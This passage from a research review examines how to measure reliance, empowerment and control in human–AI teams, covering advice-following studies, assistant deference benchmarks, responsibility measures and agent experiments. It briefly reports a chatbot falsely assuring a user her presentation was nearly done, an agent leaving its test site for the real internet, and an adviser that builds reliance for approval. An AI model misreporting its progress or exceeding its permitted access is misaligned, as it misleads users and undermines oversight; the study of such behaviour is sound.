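A cap on reliance, enforced from outside the relationship, limits how much of their guarantee people can lose, but the limit can be loose. If each round counts 10% less than the one before, a cap of 5% ensures only that a person loses no more than half of the total value at stake. A cap also does not undo harm that has already happened. Suppose reliance stays at 10%, and in every round the AI recommends a step that would permanently leave the person worse off. After 22 rounds, the chance that they have avoided such a step is less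 than 10%. Oberman also points out that the people who enforce a cap may themselves use AI.

Regular resets instead remove the incentive to build reliance. If every session ends after 15 rounds and reliance returns to zero, the adviser in the example never has time to benefit from building it. But resets wouldn't stop reliance from growing within a session if the adviser had another reason to build it or could build it faster. With a growth rate of 0.1 per round and no decay, reliance could reach 77% by the last of 15 rounds.

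Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, which is hard to achieve because the user's habit of relying on the assistant remains after the assistant's memory is deleted. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a randomised trial at Google DeepMind, in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations with some people but not with others. In every group, people became slightly more willing to take its advice each day, and memory didn't significantly speed this up. Wiping the chatbot's memory every day evidently didn't return people to where they started.

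### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is people's ability to use advice to make better plans of their own. Oberman gives the example of a driver who sees an unexpected turn on the screen, infers that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. In the model, the driver can only follow the advice or do what they would have done anyway.

Information can increase control. An adviser who tells the person where the carousel has stopped gives them back their full 2 bits, just as a sign would, and the person still picks the room. A measure based on the worst possible adviser can't capture this gain, because that adviser might lie about the position. Oberman shows that people who read the advice and think about it can guarantee at least as much as people who don't, but never more than they could with no adviser. It is an open question whether the guarantee for people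 who think about the advice also falls steadily as reliance grows.

The model also assumes that people's wants don't change. An adviser that persuaded someone to prefer the easy task could get its way even if that person followed none of its later suggestions. Oberman leaves this for future work, along with the loss of skills through disuse. If the driver forgets how to navigate, they can do less alone, and neither a cap nor a reset restores the skill.

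His example also assumes that the most helpful answers build no reliance, but the driver in his illustration came to depend on the assistant because it was usually right. An honest adviser with no interest in approval could create the same reliance.

### How often people follow advice

People seem to follow a lot of advice from AI. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had asked for personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. The advice brought no lasting improvement in well-being compared with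 talking about hobbies.

The 75.6% figure is the fraction of people who reported following some advice. We can't use it as the reliance in Oberman's model, which is the fraction of one person's behaviour that the advice directs. Some participants may have done the same thing without the advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also points out that following advice is usually rational, so a high rate doesn't show that people have stopped thinking.

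There is less evidence that relying on AI leads people to rely on it more. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who stopped evaluating what AI produced and then, when they got stuck, turned to AI even more. This resembles the growth in Oberman's model, but the conclusion is based on two students' accounts.

### Deference in real conversations

The largest study of real use, *Who's in Charge?*, covers 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, some of whom work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, used another AI model to rate each conversation for three risks: that the person might come to believe something false, let the AI make moral judgements for them, or hand over actions that ought to reflect their values.

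Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases of each kind appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. The risk was much higher in some areas, such as relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% of conversations showed at least a moderate level of one of the three risks.

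In one common pattern, people repeatedly asked the AI what to say to a partner or relative and apparently sent its text unchanged. Some later regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me". These people could have written something else at any time, so their empowerment over the message was intact. Anthropic concludes that people mostly gave up control voluntarily and that Claude went along with it.

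The study also has evidence on the incentive in Oberman's model. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with at least a moderate risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average only when people showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted moral judgements that weren't their own. If messages that build dependence are popular straight away, the adviser loses nothing by sending them, and limiting sessions to 15 rounds would no longer remove the incentive. But risky conversations don't necessarily build dependence, and developers don't have to train on raw ratings. The researchers also used one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible responses during training, to select among Claude's answers. This didn't make disempowering answers much more or much less common.

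Moderate and severe risks became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. This doesn't show that individuals came to rely on Claude more, because the researchers didn't follow the same people over time. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

The study defines disempowerment by outcomes, so it can also miss a loss of control. Someone who lets Claude make every decision and is happy with the results may not count as disempowered, even though they could guarantee very little if the advice got worse.

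### Whether assistants hand decisions back

Another approach tests the assistant instead of the user. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours they expect to support people's agency, with 500 simulated requests for each behaviour. In one set of requests, a user asks the model to make an important life decision, says they will act on the answer and gives reasons the model should decide. A model scores well if it leaves the decision to the user.

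The average score was 39.2%. Models from Anthropic averaged 59.5%, followed by Google (42.5%), Meta (30.3%), OpenAI (26.1%) and xAI (17.8%). Scores also varied widely within a company, with OpenAI's o3 scoring 48.8% and its GPT-4.1 scoring 3.5%. The typical response expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway.

Another set of requests is closer to what Oberman's model leaves out. In these, a user, typically a student, asks for help understanding a problem without being told the answer. AI models averaged 33.5%, often failing because they explained the method and then gave the answer anyway.

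An AI model graded all the responses. To check its grades, the researchers had 468 people rate 900 of the responses. The AI's scores agreed moderately well with the average human rating, and better than individual raters agreed with one another. But a low score doesn't show that anyone lost control, because the benchmark covers only a single response, and a person can ask for a recommendation, think about it and then reject it. The benchmark also tested models from 2025 and earlier, so its scores are weak evidence of how current assistants behave.

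### Feeling more capable

People who use AI every day often feel that it gives them more control. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore through video diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. The most common experience they recorded was feeling more able to shape one's own life.

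Some of the gains sound real. One parent in Singapore used a chatbot to learn about autism services and could then judge whether clinicians knew what they were doing. The parent made decisions using the chatbot's information. Oberman's model does not represent this kind of help, which may be a large part of why people value these systems.

In a more worrying account, a business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly assured her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much in other ways. Participants often dismissed serious errors like this, so bad advice may not reduce reliance as much as we hope. People with less stable lives tended to use AI for more sensitive matters, and they reported the largest gains.

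Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that a feeling of control may not correspond to any lasting ability. They also recruited frequent users, so people who had tried AI and found it useless were unlikely to take part. Several participants had doubts too. One American who used AI for data analysis caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum, and worried that he was "getting dumb". He could be right and still be better at his job with the AI than before. Finding out how much control he had kept would require testing what he could do without the AI.

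## Can each member's empowerment show who directs the team?

A person who always follows an AI's advice about which door to open has a human share of 100%, even though the AI picks every room. The opposite error is also possible, because a machine that carries out a person's orders may have much more empowerment than the person. Dividing joint empowerment differently might avoid such errors. We can test this by trying several division rules on cases where it is obvious who decides.

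### Four figures for one pair

If we use the same actions, outcomes, horizon and policies throughout, we can calculate human, AI and joint empowerment for a pair and compare them. A fourth figure is the human's empowerment when they know what the AI has done:

$$\mathcal{E}_{H\mid R} = \sum_{a_R} \pi_R(a_R)\,\max_{p(a_H)} I(A_H;S' \mid A_R=a_R).$$

We fix the AI's action at $a_R$, let the human see it, and calculate the capacity from the human's action to the outcome. We repeat this for each $a_R$ and average the capacities, weighting each by how often the AI takes that action.

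The fourth figure matters most when the outcome depends on whether two choices match. In the hallway with a light switch at each end, suppose the light is on when the switches match. If a person sets one switch and an AI sets the other, both at random, each has 0 bits of empowerment, but their joint empowerment is 1 bit. A person who can see the AI's switch first can choose whether the light is on, so the fourth figure is 1 bit.

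### Three ways to divide the total

The simplest rule divides each member's empowerment by joint empowerment, as the human share does. With the switches, this gives each member 0% and leaves the pair's 1 bit unassigned.

Another rule adapts the chain rule of information theory, which also set the upper limit on the human share. The chain rule adds the information the human's action alone gives about the outcome to the information the AI's action gives once we know the human's. We could equally start with the AI. For empowerment, the adapted rule gives the first member their own empowerment and the second member the rest of the joint empowerment. In the switches example, the first member gets 0 bits and the second gets 1, so the result depends entirely on an arbitrary order.

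The Shapley value averages a member's contribution over all the orders in which the members could join. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it for sharing out what a coalition earns. For two members, the human's part is

$$\varphi_H = \tfrac12\big[\mathcal{E}_H + (\mathcal{E}^J - \mathcal{E}_R)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{E}_H$, $\mathcal{E}_R$ and $\mathcal{E}^J$ are human, AI and joint empowerment. The first term is what the human contributes by joining first, and the second is what they contribute by joining last. With the switches, each member gets half a bit.

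An equal split doesn't show who directs the light, though it looks fair because the two members have the same abilities. If neither can see the other's switch, neither directs the light, and it isn't clear that the bit belongs to anyone. The person decides whether the light is on if they look at the AI's switch before setting their own, and the AI decides if it moves last. Joint empowerment is 1 bit in all three cases.

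### An AI that follows orders

Suppose the AI in a café can prepare any of 32 menus, but the owner gives it one of four commands and it always prepares the matching menu. The owner can bring about four different menus, so human empowerment is 2 bits. AI empowerment is 5 bits, because it is calculated over all the actions the AI could take, even though the AI always obeys. Joint empowerment is also 5 bits.

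The table compares this café, the switches, and another café where the owner picks one of four main dishes and the AI picks one of eight side dishes. The simple ratio gives the same result as the chain rule with the human first, so they share a column.

| Case | Human | AI | Joint | Human's part: ratio, or human first | Human's part: AI first | Human's part: Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
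| Owner picks the main dish, AI picks the side dish | 2 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Two switches, both set at random | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| AI obeys one of four commands | 2 bits | 5 bits | 5 bits | 40% | 0% | 20% |

The rules agree when the members control separate parts of the outcome. For the obedient AI, they give the owner a share of between 0% and 40%, yet the owner decides everything that happens. Over a year, every difference between the café's daily menus would come from the owner's commands. The rules go wrong because they count 28 menus that the AI could prepare but never does.

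The fourth figure doesn't help here. With the switches, knowing the AI's action gave the person full control, but in this café it gives the owner 0 bits. The owner controls the menu only through the AI, so once we hold the AI's action fixed, the owner's command can't change the menu.

The AI's 5 bits measure how much it could affect the menu if it stopped obeying. An owner would want to know that figure when deciding how carefully to supervise the AI, but it doesn't show who is in charge now.

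A more complicated formula wouldn't solve the problem, as two versions of the hall with four rooms show. In the first, the person names a room and a robot carries them there. The robot could go to any room but always obeys. In the second, as before, the person always follows the AI's advice. Human, AI and joint empowerment are each 2 bits in both versions, although the person decides in the first and the AI decides in the second. No formula that uses only these three numbers can distinguish them.

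A figure of zero is more informative. If none of the actions we counted would change the probabilities of the outcomes, the person can't be using those actions to direct the outcomes. The same is true of an AI whose advice everyone ignores. But we have to count early enough actions. An owner who wrote the AI's standing orders on Monday and can't change them until Friday has 0 bits of empowerment on Tuesday, even though Tuesday's menu follows those orders.

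### Correlation and timing

To find out who directs a team, we need to know whose choices affect the other member's. Records of past behaviour can mislead us about this. Suppose a café owner orders cold soup on hot days, and an AI that manages the stock buys ice on hot days. If half the days are hot, the owner's order carries 1 bit of information about the ice, although the AI never receives the order. If the owner instead picks the soup by tossing a coin for a few weeks, the correlation disappears.

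The coin toss is an intervention because we set one member's choice instead of observing it. Empowerment is also defined in terms of interventions. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, stress that the calculation makes an agent's actions independent of what the agent senses. Effective empowerment estimated from records lacks this protection. Estimators such as ESR compare moments in the same state, which removes the effect of the weather only if the state includes the weather.

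Timing offers another clue. Directed information, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use to study what people's behaviour reveals about their goals, counts influence only forward in time. We can apply it to two agents as well. If $H_t$ and $R_t$ are what the human and the AI do in round $t$, the directed information from the human to the AI over $n$ rounds is

$$I(H\to R) = \sum_{t=2}^{n} I(H_{1:t-1};\,R_t \mid R_{1:t-1}).$$

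Each term measures, in bits, how much the human's earlier actions help predict the AI's next action beyond what the AI's own past predicts. Swapping the letters gives the AI's influence on the human.

For example, suppose the owner picks one of two soups at random each day and the AI cooks it the next day. Over ten days, the owner's picks and the AI's soups share 9 bits of mutual information, which is the same in both directions. The directed information is 9 bits from the owner to the AI and 0 bits from the AI to the owner, so it correctly shows that the owner leads.

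Directed information can still misidentify the leader if both members respond to the same thing at different times. Suppose the AI now reads an accurate forecast and buys ice the evening before each hot day, while the owner sees the weather in the morning and orders cold soup. The AI's purchase comes first and predicts the order perfectly. If hot days come at random, directed information indicates that the AI leads the owner by 1 bit a day, although the owner never looks at the ice. An AI that overheard the owner planning the next day's menu and started cooking early would also look like the leader. To rule out such cases, we would have to make the AI buy ice on random evenings and check whether the owner's orders changed.

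### Influence on the other member

Transfer empowerment is the channel capacity from one member's actions to the other's sensors. Researchers devised it to keep artificial companions close to the people they help, but they have disagreed about which direction to measure.

In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used it for a computer-controlled character that accompanies the player of a simple dungeon game. On each turn, the companion takes the action with the highest expected value of

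$$0.5\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{player}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{companion}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{companion}\to\text{player}}.$$

The last term is transfer empowerment from the companion to the player. In one scenario, the player walked down a narrow corridor, where the companion would have fewer possible moves. A companion guided only by its own empowerment would stay in the middle of the room. When this term had a weight of at least 0.3, the companion followed the player, because it had to be nearby to affect what the player perceived. The researchers controlled the player in all four test scenarios, so the tests illustrate the idea but don't measure whether real players benefit.

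Salge and Polani instead recommend transfer empowerment from the human to the robot. One reason is that influence can depend on how the other member reacts. If a robot responds consistently to a person's wave, the person can learn to direct it by waving. A robot trained to increase human-to-robot transfer can do so by improving its own responses. Robot-to-human transfer would depend on the person's reactions, which the robot can't redesign and the person shouldn't have to adapt.

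The other reason is that two members often can't both control the same thing. In one of their simulations, a robot switches itself off if a person comes too close. This gives the person influence over the robot's position in a ring around themselves, and the robot loses control of its position in that same ring. A robot rewarded for its influence over a person would have a reason to compete for such control.

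The second reason seems stronger, because influence over a person need not benefit them. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) describes an enemy game character that tries to lower the player's empowerment. The enemy's objective also rewards transfer empowerment from the enemy to the player, because an enemy, like the friendly companion, has to stay where it can affect the player. The two characters can therefore score equally well on transfer empowerment.

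Human-to-robot transfer doesn't fully describe who directs the team either. Salge and Polani note that the calculation doesn't depend on how the robot responds to each action, as long as it responds consistently. A robot that always went left when the person pointed right would score as well as one that went right. Transfer also doesn't measure how much an influence matters. A person who can only switch a robot off has at most 1 bit of influence over whether it is running, but that bit may matter more than all the others.

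Measuring influence on sensors can also give the wrong answer about who directs whom, so it works better to measure each member's influence on what the other does next. If a robot carries a person to one of four rooms, the person can see which room they are in, so the robot has 2 bits of influence on the person's sensors even though it only follows orders. The table applies the better measure to the two versions of the hall.

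| | Robot obeys the person | Person obeys the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| AI empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Joint empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Person's influence on the AI's next action | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| AI's influence on the person's next action | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The last two rows identify the director correctly. In longer relationships, though, both figures will usually be above zero. A person might tell an adviser on Monday that they like room 3 and then follow its advice to go there on Tuesday. If we look only at Tuesday, the adviser seems to be in charge, but its advice follows from what the person said on Monday. The person may in turn like room 3 because of something the adviser said the week before. A team whose members influence each other like this may not have a single director.

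### What the automation leaves undecided

Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, start from what a team does instead of what its members could do. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human's responsibility for an outcome $Z$ as

$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)},$$

where $Y$ stands for everything the automated system measured, concluded and selected. The measure is therefore the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the automation's part. By "responsibility" they mean causal contribution, not blame.

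Suppose a factory inspector accepts or rejects each item after a machine shows a red or green light. Each light appears half the time, and the inspector is equally likely to follow either one.

| How often the inspector follows the light | Human responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 81% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

An inspector who goes against the light one time in ten has almost half the responsibility, because we can't predict when the exceptions will come. The responsibility score is therefore different from reliance. It also doesn't measure the quality of the decisions, since an inspector who ignores the light and tosses a coin scores 100%.

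Douer and Meyer wrote partly about autonomous weapons, for which governments often promise to keep a human "in the loop". They modelled an operator who always makes the final decision to attack or hold back, and who combines their own observations with the system's classification as well as possible. If the system is more than twice as good as the operator at distinguishing targets, the operator's responsibility falls below 20%, and if it is three times as good, their responsibility is close to zero. Human empowerment stays at 1 bit throughout, because the operator can still choose either action.

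An operator and a system with similar abilities don't always share responsibility equally. The operator has 40% to 60% of the responsibility when both are good at the task, but 60% to 80% when both are poor, because a poor system adds little to what the operator already knows. The operator should also rely less on a system whose designers weigh mistakes differently than the operator does. In one comparison where the system was three times as good as the operator, a large difference in these values raised human responsibility from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

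Real people may not combine information so well, so Douer and Meyer (2019) tested their predictions in the laboratory in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. In the first experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors who judged whether a rectangle on a screen came from a group of shorter, intact items or a group of longer, defective ones. The lengths in the two groups overlapped a great deal for half the students and much less for the others, which made the second half more accurate. A red or green light showed a system's classification of the item. Each student judged 100 items with a system that was right 87% of the time and 100 with one that was right 69% of the time. They gained one point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

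| Student's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Best human responsibility | Measured human responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The students made the final decision in every case, so the human share would be 100% in all four rows. Their measured responsibility varied from 46% to 85%, mostly as the model predicted. The exception was the less accurate students with the accurate system, who contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They distinguished the items less well than the system did by itself, so they would have done better by following the light. When only the result matters, people who insist on taking part can evidently keep too much control.

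Across two experiments, the students' own ratings of their contribution also correlated strongly with the model's predictions. People seem to have a reasonable sense of how much they contribute to a simple task with immediate feedback, but they may not when the feedback comes months later.

The measure requires many decisions made while both members' habits are stable. If a person gradually comes to rely on an AI over a year, the year's average won't describe the team accurately at either the beginning or the end. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) propose a separate measure for a single event. In their example, 20% of cases are real alarms. A warning from the system alone would raise the probability to 72%, while the person's own observation alone would lower it to 1%. Together they give 8%, which is much closer to the person's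 estimate than to the system's, and the person's share of the information is 79%. If the person rejects the alarm and it turns out to be real, they contributed most of the information but still made a reasonable decision. This calculation assumes that the person combined the evidence correctly, which an investigator usually can't observe.

### When two choices overlap

Douer and Meyer's measure is in effect the chain rule with the automation always first, so the human gets only what is left over. This works for an AI that gives advice. If the person in the hall always follows the advice, their responsibility is 0%, whereas the human share was 100%. But the same formula also gives 0% for a person whose orders the robot obeys, because the robot's selected action fixes the outcome. The measure therefore suits systems in which the machine goes first and the person decides, but it fails when a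 person gives orders to a machine.

It also attributes everything the two members have in common to the automation. Imagine a doctor and a diagnostic program that examine the same patients and are always right. The program's answer leaves no uncertainty about the doctor's, so the doctor's responsibility is 0%, although the doctor would have reached every diagnosis alone. If we instead measured the program's responsibility given the doctor's answer, it would be 0%.

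Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend a method that gives such overlaps their own category. Partial information decomposition separates the information that two sources carry about an outcome into four parts. Some is unique to one source or to the other, some is redundant because either source provides it, and some is synergistic because it is available only from both together. For a human and an AI,

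$$I(A_H;S') = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_H, \qquad I(A_R;S') = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_R,$$

$$I(A_H,A_R;S') = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_H + \text{Un}_R + \text{Syn}.$$

With the two light switches, all of the pair's 1 bit is synergistic, meaning that neither switch carries any of it on its own. This is why each way of dividing the bit seemed arbitrary.

But there are three equations for four unknowns, so we need another rule to find the parts. A common rule sets the redundant information equal to the smaller of $I(A_H;S')$ and $I(A_R;S')$. In the café where the owner picks one of four main dishes and the AI independently picks one of eight side dishes, this rule gives 2 bits of redundant information, 1 bit unique to the AI, 2 bits of synergistic information and none unique to the owner. This is wrong, because the side dish carries no information about the main dish. A sensible rule would give 2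 unique bits to the owner and 3 to the AI. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the common rule doesn't suit every kind of data. Researchers have proposed many others, but some of the properties they want from a rule are incompatible, so none is best for all purposes.

Even a perfect rule would not show who gives the orders. When the robot obeys the person and the person names each room equally often, the command and the robot's action carry the same 2 bits about the outcome. Any rule that allows no negative parts counts those 2 bits as entirely redundant. The same is true when the person obeys the AI. The two teams' records have identical statistics, so telling the teams apart requires timing information or an intervention.

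The method can show whether a team's members complement one another, which also matters. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment with groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know the group's size or one another's guesses, and heard only whether the total was too high or too low. Groups in all conditions showed some synergy, but only those whose agents were instructed to think about what the others might do settled into stable coordination. Redundancy and synergy predicted success only in combination, which suggests that the agents needed both a shared aim and different roles. The analysis combines results from pairs and triples of agents, so it describes the group without identifying a leader.

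### Language-model agents

Measuring one agent's influence is easier than dividing a team's influence among its members, and it can help show who has control. In one experiment, Song and colleagues changed a shop's administration website so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before starting its task. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, did this in 137 of 182 attempts.

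The estimated effective empowerment of typing in valid login details averaged 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the approximation.) The difference came mainly from the password. Nobody had labelled logging in as important, so a similar estimate might help people notice when an agent gains access to something powerful. This agent needed to log in to do what the user had asked, but one that stole a password for its own purposes could produce the same increase.

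Like the useless switches on the control panel, behaviour that helps no one can also produce high estimates. On tasks involving the forum Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test site and went onto the real internet in 40% of its attempts. It did poorly on the tasks, but its estimated empowerment was fairly high because it reached so many different pages. In a simulated shop's customer service, smaller models invented many different invalid commands and got different error messages, which also raised their estimates.

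Song and colleagues also point out that their measure doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. This is a serious omission when studying who directs a team, because an adviser has only this kind of influence.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question in *Who Takes the Lead?*, where a person and a language model solve a maze together. Each controls one marker, and the team succeeds as soon as either marker reaches the target. On every turn, the model can move its own marker, ask the person to move in a recommended direction, or hand the move over without a recommendation. The person can ignore the recommendation. This setup separates who moves from who chooses the direction, which counting the person's moves would not do.

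The researchers varied which marker started closer to the target. Three of the four models could reliably solve the mazes alone. When their own marker was at least as close as the person's, these models almost always moved first. When the person's marker was closer, they gave the person the first move about 80% of the time. The fourth model, Command R, solved only 22% of the mazes alone. It asked the person to move on 60% to 65% of turns, and whose marker was closer made little difference. Frequent human involvement can therefore result from a good division of labour or from a weak model.

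Every time a model handed over a first move, it recommended a direction. The models could see the whole maze and the person could see only the area around their marker, so it made sense for the models to offer directions. The people were four of the researchers, who played 480 games in total and may not have behaved like ordinary users. Still, someone who counted moves would conclude that the person was leading whenever their marker was closer, even though the model had chosen who would move and suggested where. To find out who chose the route, an experimenter would have to change the recommendations at random and see how often the person's moves changed with them.
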